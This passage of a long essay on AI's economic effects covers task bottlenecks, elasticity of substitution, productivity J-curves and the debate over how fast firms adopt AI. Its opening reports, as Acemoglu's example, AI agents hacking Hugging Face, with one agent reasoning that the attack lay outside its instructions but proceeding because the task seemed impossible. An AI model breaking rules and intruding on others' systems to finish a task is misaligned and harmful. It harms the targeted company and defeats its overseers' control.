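Daron Acemoglu (2026) suspects that the training itself is part of the problem. He argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that AI companies repeatedly adjust the same model to score well on particular measures, such as completed tasks or users' approval. Each round may add an ability but distort the model's behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and lists cheating, overconfidence and flattery among its signs.

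Acemoglu's main example is the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its instructions, but went ahead because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. He concludes that companies should use simpler measures that are harder to game and restrict models to well-defined fields, such as legal work.

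In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans replies that a system can be "super AND distorted". AI safety researchers have long warned about very capable machines that pursue badly chosen goals, so bad behaviour is not evidence that a model lacks ability. Gans also thinks restricting AI to safe fields would prevent people from experimenting and discovering new uses. He expects people to learn to manage AI's faults, as they have learned to manage one another's.

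Gans is right that the hacking doesn't show a lack of ability, since breaking into another company's systems takes considerable skill. Acemoglu also predicts that models will become more likely to "malfunction and collapse" as people demand more of them. He presents this as a suspicion, because models are too complex for anyone to trace exactly what each round of training does, but scores on both the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply. Neither test measures whether an agent would break rules to finish a task. An employer might refuse to leave an agent that breaks rules unsupervised, however capable, and people would then keep part of the job.

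### What would settle the question

Better memory would be a good test of Mollick's argument. Suppose a new model could remember what it learned at work, and within months it became much better at bookkeeping, project management and open-ended research without separate training for each. This would show that one weakness had been holding AI back in many kinds of work, and AI might then pass the threshold in many jobs together. If developers instead had to collect data and design training for each kind of work, AI would probably pass the threshold one job at a time, as Toner's account suggests.

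The Remote Labor Index could provide similar evidence sooner. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures in 2025 happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where checking means looking at something or trying it out. If scores in all of these fields rose together when agents learned to check visual work, that would support Mollick. The overall score seems to have jumped. In Anthropic's figures from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent, roughly half of Claude Fable 5.2's score. But an overall score cannot show whether one improvement or many caused the rise.

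To test whether the chasm is growing, researchers would need to measure how long AI takes to master open-ended tasks after it masters checkable ones of similar difficulty. Comparing test scores can be misleading, because scores cannot go above 100 percent. Even if open-ended work always lagged by a year, the gap in scores would widen while AI was mastering the checkable tasks and shrink as it caught up on the open-ended ones. A delay that grew from one year to two as the tasks got harder would support Kapoor and colleagues. If the delay fell to a few months, jaggedness would soon be a much weaker reason to expect gradual change.

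## How much does output rise when only some tasks are automated?

If AI's abilities stay uneven, people will keep doing some tasks long after machines have taken over others. For example, ten workers in an office might process insurance claims, each doing one of ten equal steps. If machines then did nine of the steps instantly and for free, the office would process ten times as many claims if all ten workers could do the last step, but no more than before if only one of them could.

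Machines do 90 percent of the work in both offices. When Amodei said that automating 90 percent of a job makes people about ten times as productive, he was describing the office where everyone can move to the last step. People who expect slow growth think the economy is often more like the office where not everyone can.

The office needs each step exactly once per claim. Most of the economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, people need tasks in fixed proportions, as in the office. As σ rises, it becomes easier to make up for less of one task with more of another. But as long as σ is below 1, every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make total output unlimited.

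### The bottleneck formula

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the American economy. In their model, output is

Y = [Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and αᵢ is the task's importance. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

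Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, while the amount of every other task stays the same. The gain in output follows in three steps:

1. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As machines do more and more of the automated tasks, those tasks' part of the sum in the brackets shrinks to zero.
2. In a competitive market, each task's part of the sum is proportional to its share of costs. The other tasks therefore make up 1 − s of the original sum.
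3. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

This is the same as

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely good software would raise output by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that someone could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of that goes to such work, so s is one third. Output would then rise by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3 (they report 18) and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5.

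The table shows how many times larger output becomes for different values of σ.

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Half of all labour (s = 1/3) | Almost everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 89 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, while Epoch AI's GATE simulation uses about 0.6. The choice makes little difference to the gain from automating software, but when machines do 95 percent of the work, output rises less than fourfold with the lower value and almost ninetyfold with the higher one. This helps explain why GATE produces very fast growth while people still do many tasks.

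*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay for a general audience, also finds that automating all cognitive labour raises output by 19 percent. But Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the essay treats cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs, not a third. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, so the two results match only by coincidence.

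### Where the displaced workers go

The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, as in the office where only one worker can do the last step. But many people who lost work to AI would look for other work, so the other tasks would gain workers.

If AI does half of labour's work, the remaining labour and the existing capital each account for a third of the original costs. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks, and do them as well as the workers already there, the amount of labour in those tasks doubles. With σ at 0.5, output becomes 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or twice what it was. Over time, investment could also double the work that other machines do.

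| Change in the remaining tasks | Gain in output if σ = 0.3 | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 50% |
| Labour doubles | 48% | 100% |
| Labour and capital both double | 138% | 200% |

At σ = 0.3, moving the workers raises the gain from 19 to 48 percent, almost as much as raising σ to 0.5 would. The second row is optimistic, though, because an accountant cannot quickly match an experienced electrician.

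Changing how people spend their time within a job is easier. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the bottleneck tasks that remain. Those tasks become more valuable, so workers' income can rise even as machines do more of their job. Measures that only count the tasks in a job that AI can do will therefore exaggerate how many people AI displaces.

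### Two estimates from 2024

The bottleneck formula applies when automated tasks cost nothing, but much of today's AI only makes tasks somewhat cheaper. When the savings are small, σ hardly matters, and the gain in output is roughly the share of costs affected multiplied by the percentage saved.

Acemoglu used this kind of reasoning in 2024 to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. His estimate was low because he expected modest savings on a small share of the economy's work, not because of bottlenecks. The share was small partly because he assumed that firms would automate only 23 percent of the affected tasks.

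Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year. They questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or a little over 7 percent after a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Higher adoption could explain only part of the difference, because Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.71 percent would have risen only to about 3 percent if firms had automated all of the affected tasks. The rest must come from different estimates of how much work AI affects or how much it saves.

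Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they use evidence from before AI agents could finish many projects on their own. An estimate for today's AI would have to assume a larger share of tasks and probably larger savings.

### Computers and the evidence on σ

Jones's favourite evidence for weak links is the computer. Desktop computers now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. But Conversable Economist quotes him as saying that "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

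The share of American business income that goes to computers also suggests that σ is below 1. According to Jones and Tonetti, it rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper.

That is still a surprisingly small fall. If σ were 0.3 and computers did only the tasks they did in the 1970s, the enormous increase in computing power would have reduced their share to almost nothing. It fell so little because people kept giving computers new tasks. The history of computers therefore supports weak links, but it also shows that machines can do more and more tasks.

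Jones and Tonetti also rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many such studies puts the elasticity at about 0.3, while two recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms can replace workers by giving machines new tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. A σ of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable choice but not a precise one, and even 0.5 would give much larger gains.

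How easily AI can replace people may also change over time. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Scale* that firms have to pay to train or adapt AI for a task before they can use it. That cost is easier to justify when a firm has a lot of the task to do. AI may therefore replace workers readily in a large company and hardly at all in a small one, even if both need the same kind of work.

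### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

To forecast how quickly the remaining weak links will disappear, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. No official statistics record this. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report.

For each industry, they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential both in 1950 and today. In car manufacturing, for example, these could include assembling engines, fitting windscreens and managing the factory. They then asked what percentage of each task was done by machines in years about a decade apart, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.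 Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti combined this rate with official data on output, wages and capital. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible because work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. Their accounting equation is

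TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (growth of machines' productivity − growth of people's productivity)

The productivity terms measure how well machines and people do the tasks they already have. For private business since 1950, baseline growth is about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches actual TFP growth. Almost all of that growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

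A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker would not have. An AI system that only matched office workers at the same cost would therefore raise output very little at first, even if it replaced millions of them.

According to Jones and Tonetti, private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have held the economy back.

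These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the calculation would show machines improving 0.1 points a year faster than people, not 3.6. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In the instructions they published for the car industry, they told ChatGPT to consider how many farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from their work on agriculture. The results also depend on σ: with σ at 0.1, the share of growth that depends on new automation falls from 87 to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which means that TFP would have fallen without new automation.

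Their estimates have also changed between versions. In January they found that essentially all TFP growth since 1950 depended on new automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. Part of the difference may come from how that contribution is defined, since the immediate gain from each switch is zero and the later gains depend on how much time is allowed to pass.

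### Three paths in the long run

In the forecasting part of the model, higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This is a version of the research loop for the whole economy. Where it leads depends on the last few human tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

- Some tasks always need people. If machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of the work, output rises 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the other 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.
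- Machines take over every task by some date. Labour then no longer limits production, as in Y = AK, and growth explodes because the machines also keep improving.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth can then settle at a steady rate or explode, depending on how strongly research and automation reinforce each other.

Jones and Tonetti use the last possibility as their baseline. They measure the strength of the loop with a number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, output per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

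long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth. If the future resembles the past, Φ is 0.95, and population growth of 1 percent a year eventually leads to economic growth of 19 percent a year. One of the best-known arguments for slow change therefore implies growth faster than Amodei expects, but only after far more than a century.

Such a high long-run rate depends on Φ being just below 1. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is roughly

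Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output

Based on past patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1. If σ were 0.1, Φ would be about 0.8 and long-run growth would be only 4 percent a year. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. The evidence cannot rule out either value of σ, so the model is unreliable for the distant future. It is more useful for the next few decades, because growth speeds up slowly when Φ is near 1.

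### The simulations and their revisions

In the March 2026 draft, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The three long-run possibilities look almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from economic growth alone which one was happening.

In another simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks when the model breaks down, but growth would be extremely fast for years before that.

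Even with this favourable assumption, the explosion takes about 40 years. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly twice the usual American rate, so the real economy is already behind the simulation. If the same process began in 2027, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

The forecasts have changed since the first drafts, though not all in the same direction. In January, Jones and Tonetti expected faster growth to add 19 percent to incomes by 2060 if past patterns continued, but by March they expected 13 percent. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth than the March forecast if past patterns continue, and much faster growth in the simulation based on computers. The blog Bayesian Investor, citing the newer version of the paper, reports that growth in this simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040.

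The same blog gives the newer value of σ as 0.2 and the automation rate as about 2 percent a year. A lower σ makes bottlenecks tighter, while faster automation removes them sooner. The two changes almost cancel out in the formula for Φ, where the ratio is now 2/0.8, or 2.5, compared with 1.7/0.7, or 2.4, before. This may be why the forecast based on past patterns barely moved. That forecast has shown a slow acceleration through all the revisions so far, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

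### Could the bottlenecks end sooner?

Most of Coey's objections to the January draft still apply. One is to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on bottlenecks, where research would help most, because anyone who could automate an expensive bottleneck task would make a great deal of money.

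Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a related model in which machines get better at a task as they collect data about it. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

But inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured already includes its effects. Directed research would speed up automation only if the incentive became stronger or inventors became better at responding to it. Both are plausible, because the remaining human tasks take a larger share of spending as machines make other work cheaper, and AI could help inventors. Still, people continue to do some tasks because they are hard to automate, even though others have wanted to automate them.

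Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, and letting companies increase their number by investing. The model can already represent them as machines that take over many tasks at once. If they could do only remote work, the rest of the economy would still limit output, and the gain would be closer to the figures for automating half of all labour. If they could also control robots that did everything else, the economy would be on the path to full automation. Digital workers are therefore mainly a reason to expect faster automation, and they do not show that weak links are unimportant.

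Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a machine either does a whole task or none of it, so in their model better computers never help people do the tasks that remain human. But many people use AI as an assistant. If an AI system helped the one skilled worker in the office do the last step twice as fast, output would double, even with a person still doing that step. This is probably the most important omission for the next few years, because AI can help with many bottleneck tasks long before it can take them over.

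The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects the human bottlenecks to end around 2030, when general-purpose robots should match a typical person. Growth would then reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and σ would no longer matter much because people would no longer be the weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also mentions a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

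The point about σ is correct. In the model, a low σ slows growth only while humans still do some essential tasks. The blogger also has reason to doubt a forecast based on the past, since Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much work.

The date of 2030 is much harder to defend. The blogger argues that AI's rapid progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones, because robots now learn well enough and mostly need more data, more computing and ordinary engineering. But progress on mental tasks is weak evidence of how long that engineering will take. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people could still be doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. A robot would have to do such work safely in places its designers had never seen.

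The blogger replies that people may keep doing some of these tasks without slowing growth, because companies do not depend on those tasks to expand. This is true of growth in the number of robots and factories, but GDP also includes elder care and kindergarten teaching. If spending shifted towards such services, as Moll and Imas think it could, GDP growth would slow no matter how quickly companies built factories.

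## Why do organisations take time to use AI well?

Bottleneck tasks limit what a firm can gain from AI even if it uses AI perfectly. Most firms also need time to learn to use it well, because they have to change how their staff work. If this takes many years, the economy will change gradually even if AI passes the capability threshold soon. The delay is a much weaker reason to expect slow change if it lasts months.

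### One AI system in one firm

Suppose an insurance company wants to buy an AI system that can process claims as accurately as its experienced staff. The system will need customers' records, which may be spread over several databases, and someone has to decide which records it may read. Lawyers and security staff then have to approve the purchase. Amodei, whose company sells such systems, described this stage to Patel in their February 2026 conversation. He said the leaders of a large firm have to be sure that the product is worth, say, $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

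Engineers also have to connect the system to the firm's older software. AI can write most of the code, but as Amodei pointed out, someone still has to tell it to. The claims staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which garages tend to inflate their bills. If they don't pass this knowledge on, the system will approve claims that they would have questioned. They have little reason to share it if they expect the system to replace them.

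The firm also has to find out whether the system works with its own customers. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Once the system is running, people have to check its work. Suppose it processes 1,000 claims a day and gets ten wrong. If nobody knows which ten, someone has to check all 1,000. If processing a claim by hand takes 30 minutes and checking one takes five, staff spend about 83 hours a day on work that used to take 500. The firm saves five sixths of the labour, and would save the rest if it stopped checking. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but managers would still have to decide how many to accept and who is responsible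 for them.

| Step | What better AI could speed up | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Finding and cleaning records | Which records the system may read |
| Security approval | Testing for weaknesses | How much risk to accept |
| Older software | Writing and testing connections | When to replace programs that still work |
| Undocumented knowledge | Interviewing staff and studying past cases | Whether to share what they know |
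| Changed roles | Planning and training | Who does which work, and who loses a job |
| Checking | Avoiding errors and flagging doubtful cases | When to stop checking everything |
| Responsibility for errors | Recording the reasons for each decision | Who answers for mistakes and pays for them |

If a project takes 20 months and people spend 12 of them on these decisions, it would still take a year even if AI did all the technical work instantly. But people can decide faster when they have more to gain. Amodei said many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

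### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology often seem to become less productive before they become more productive, a pattern that looks roughly like a letter J on a chart. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this pattern to complementary investment, which national statistics mostly miss. Statisticians count a firm's new warehouse as part of the economy's output, but when its staff spend a year reorganising data and learning new procedures, statisticians count the hours they work and not what they create.

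Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces services worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers and prepare the firm for AI. In the third year they return to their old work, and AI makes everyone 20 percent more productive.

| Year | Output that statistics count | Uncounted investment | Total | Change in measured productivity since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
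| Before | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | – |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | −10% |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | −10% |
| 3 | $12 million | $0 | $12 million | +20% |

The firm never becomes less productive if we count the investment. But its measured productivity falls by 10 percent, then rises by 33 percent in the third year, when the real increase is 20 percent. Statistics therefore understate growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off.

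The investment might also fail. If output had only returned to $10 million in the third year, the first two years would have looked the same. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that a firm's weak early results will always be followed by gains.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include the uncounted investment that went with computers and software, they calculate that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than official figures at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version of their paper, the gap was 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, decades after firms began to buy computers. If firms also keep investing in new ways to use AI, statistics could understate its benefits for a long time.

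Some of the dip can be a real loss. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American factories. Productivity fell at first after factories adopted AI, and there were signs of disruption such as a build-up of half-finished goods. The Census Bureau's version of the study reports that profits fell too. Early adopters later grew faster on average if they got through the initial losses, but a manager deciding whether to adopt AI has to consider that the firm might not recover. The data predate ChatGPT, and a chatbot is much easier to install than AI that controls a production line.

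*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI-assisted programming is at the bottom of the J-curve because firms have adopted the tools but are still behind on specifying what they want and checking what they get.

### The company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code.

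The company succeeded in the tenth month. Active developers averaged about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because productive developers chose to use AI more.

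The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level. They give a range because they cannot tell how much of the increase that everyone saw at the same time was due to AI.

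The delay moved to code review, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by using AI to review the code too. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but reversals are a crude measure, because code can contain security flaws or be hard to maintain for years before anyone reverses it.

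This company shows little sign of a J-curve, at least in pull requests, because output rose as soon as people started using the tools. It also changed its review process within months. But it was an unusually favourable case: it sold software with AI features, put no limit on spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. An insurance company whose claims software dates from the 1990s might see a gain closer to 12 percent.

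### From writing code to software that people use

A pull request is only one step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work on their own.

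| Measure | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. The increase in lines of code means little, since AI tends to write longer programs. But releases grew much less than pull requests, which suggests that the doubling He and colleagues observed may have produced a much smaller increase in new products.

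Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and the human work at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the Demirer model, the earlier stage's output has a weight of about 75 percent and human effort 25 percent. The bottleneck formula implies that unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59) if people there worked no faster.

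The estimate is based on autocomplete, which only helps people write code. Newer agents also prepare whole pull requests, and they increased the number of pull requests by more than the model predicts. So the bottleneck moves to later steps as AI improves, and the gap between coding and releases may shrink.

Customers are another source of delay. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. On Google's and Chrome's app stores, downloads of new products in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones.

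Better AI could help with the first problem by making better apps. It would help less with the second, because people have limited time to try new software. App stores also leave out programs that companies write for their own use, such as an insurer's software for automating claims, and these may be where AI-assisted programming is most valuable.

### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor predict decades of gradual change, gives a general account of these delays. It divides progress into four stages:

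- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products.
- **Diffusion:** organisations change their processes, and societies change their laws and norms, to make good use of them.

Each stage has its own causes of delay. In the slides for Narayanan's talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, these include the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, the time people need to learn new tools, and the time organisations need to change. Factories, for example, had to reorganise to benefit from electricity.

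Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improving AI to remove these delays. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. For example, however quickly a model improved itself, it would still need the insurer's permission to read medical records.

The words "and should be" make the forecast partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people ought to stay in control of AI, and predict that businesses will mostly choose this because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work instructing AI and checking what it does. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved some way in the opposite direction by letting AI take over much of the checking within a year. Mistakes in its software may do less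 harm than mistakes in a hospital, but the case shows that firms under pressure can quickly remove human checks that slow them down.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani to set out a revised position and announce a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor and colleagues compare how seriously people take AI's potential with how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. STABL aims to take both seriously. It calls AI transformative, expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly and plans to study whether AI can automate AI research.

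Kapoor and colleagues still think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than progress in AI's capabilities, but they now emphasise that people can remove obstacles. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. A forecast of slow change therefore depends more on people's choices, because AI could spread faster if firms and governments reformed their procedures.

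### Is diffusion an excuse for weak models?

Patel challenged this reasoning when he spoke to Amodei in February 2026. He called diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot do the work. He thought AI workers should be easier to take on than people, so he doubted that diffusion could explain why firms still hired people. If he is right, adoption is slow mainly because AI is not yet capable enough, and adoption should speed up sharply once it is.

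Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as a reason to dismiss AI, but he said the delay is real. He cited Claude Code, which developers can set up very easily. Individual programmers and start-ups still adopt such products many months before large companies do. Both groups can buy the same product, so a weak model is unlikely to explain why large companies adopt it later.

He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This shows that many customers can start buying AI quickly, although a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work.

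Anthropic's spending suggests that Amodei takes the delay seriously. He thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after a "country of geniuses" arrived, or possibly five. Companies have to order data centres a year or two in advance, and he said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue but earned only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore bought less than it would have if it had expected customers to adopt AI immediately.

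Patel also asked why AI had not produced a "renaissance of software" if it made programmers so productive. Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work about 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Results that Demirer and colleagues published three months later partly answer Patel's question. Developers produced more software, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in code, and people did not use more of it.

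Patel and Amodei are each right about part of the delay. Claude Code shows that large firms can be slow to adopt a product that already works. But some of what looks like slow adoption is due to weak technology, as when staff check every answer because the model makes too many mistakes. Amodei's longest estimate of the delay is five years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. So the coasts disagree more about how long adoption takes than about whether it takes time.

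### Are AI workers easier to hire than people?

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out how much firms already know about employing people. An insurer that hires a claims handler has a standard contract, a payroll, a training course and a manager who has supervised dozens of others. It knows roughly what mistakes a new employee will make and how to handle them. When it takes on its first AI worker, it has to create much of this from scratch.

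Some of AI's advantages bring new risks. An AI system can learn from a company's files in minutes only if it is allowed to read them, and few firms would give a new employee access to everything. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one of 100 claims handlers misreads a clause in a policy, the firm gets about 1 percent of the affected claims wrong, but if 100 copies of an AI system do the work and misread the clause, it gets all of them wrong. Firms therefore have good reason to test AI more thoroughly than they would test a person.

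AI workers are probably harder to take on than people at first and much easier later. Once a firm has approved a system, connected it to its existing software and decided who is responsible for errors, it can add copies almost immediately, whereas it would have to recruit and train every new person. An insurer might spend two years on trials with little to show for them and then automate most of its claims handling in a few months. If many firms went through this at about the same time, slow adoption today would be a poor guide to the speed of change a few years later.

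### Could new firms displace slow ones?

A new insurer could avoid much of this work by designing its business around AI from the start. It would have no old software to connect and no staff whose roles had to change. *Lab vs. Life* mentions this as a likely reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because even if most firms are slow, a few quick ones could take their customers, as Uber took customers from taxi companies.

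Several findings support the idea. The programmers in He and colleagues' study gained more from AI in newer code. In the factory study, McElheran and her colleagues found that older firms struggled most. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that factories with newer systems, such as cloud computing, were more likely to use AI, but those with older on-site systems were not.

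But established firms have advantages too. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* cites research by Babina and others, which found that the gains from investing in AI were concentrated among larger firms. These firms have more data, more customers and more work to spread the cost over. As the app stores show, making a product cheaply helps little if nobody notices it. A new insurer would also need a licence, enough money to pay large claims and customers who trusted it to pay.

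New firms also need time to grow. Suppose firms built around AI start with 1 percent of an industry's sales while the sales of older firms stay the same. If the new firms grow by 50 percent a year, they need more than 11 years to catch up. They need between six and seven years if they double their sales every year, and two years if they grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic did. Few businesses can grow that fast unless they sell something customers can start using at once, such as software.

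An established insurer that lost a tenth of its customers to a new rival would have a strong reason to approve AI projects that its managers had delayed for years, and it could also buy the rival. Competition could speed up adoption long before new firms won most of the market. This pressure is strongest where customers can switch easily, as in software and online services, and much weaker for hospitals, schools and government offices.

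## Can law, public opinion and physical supply slow the change?

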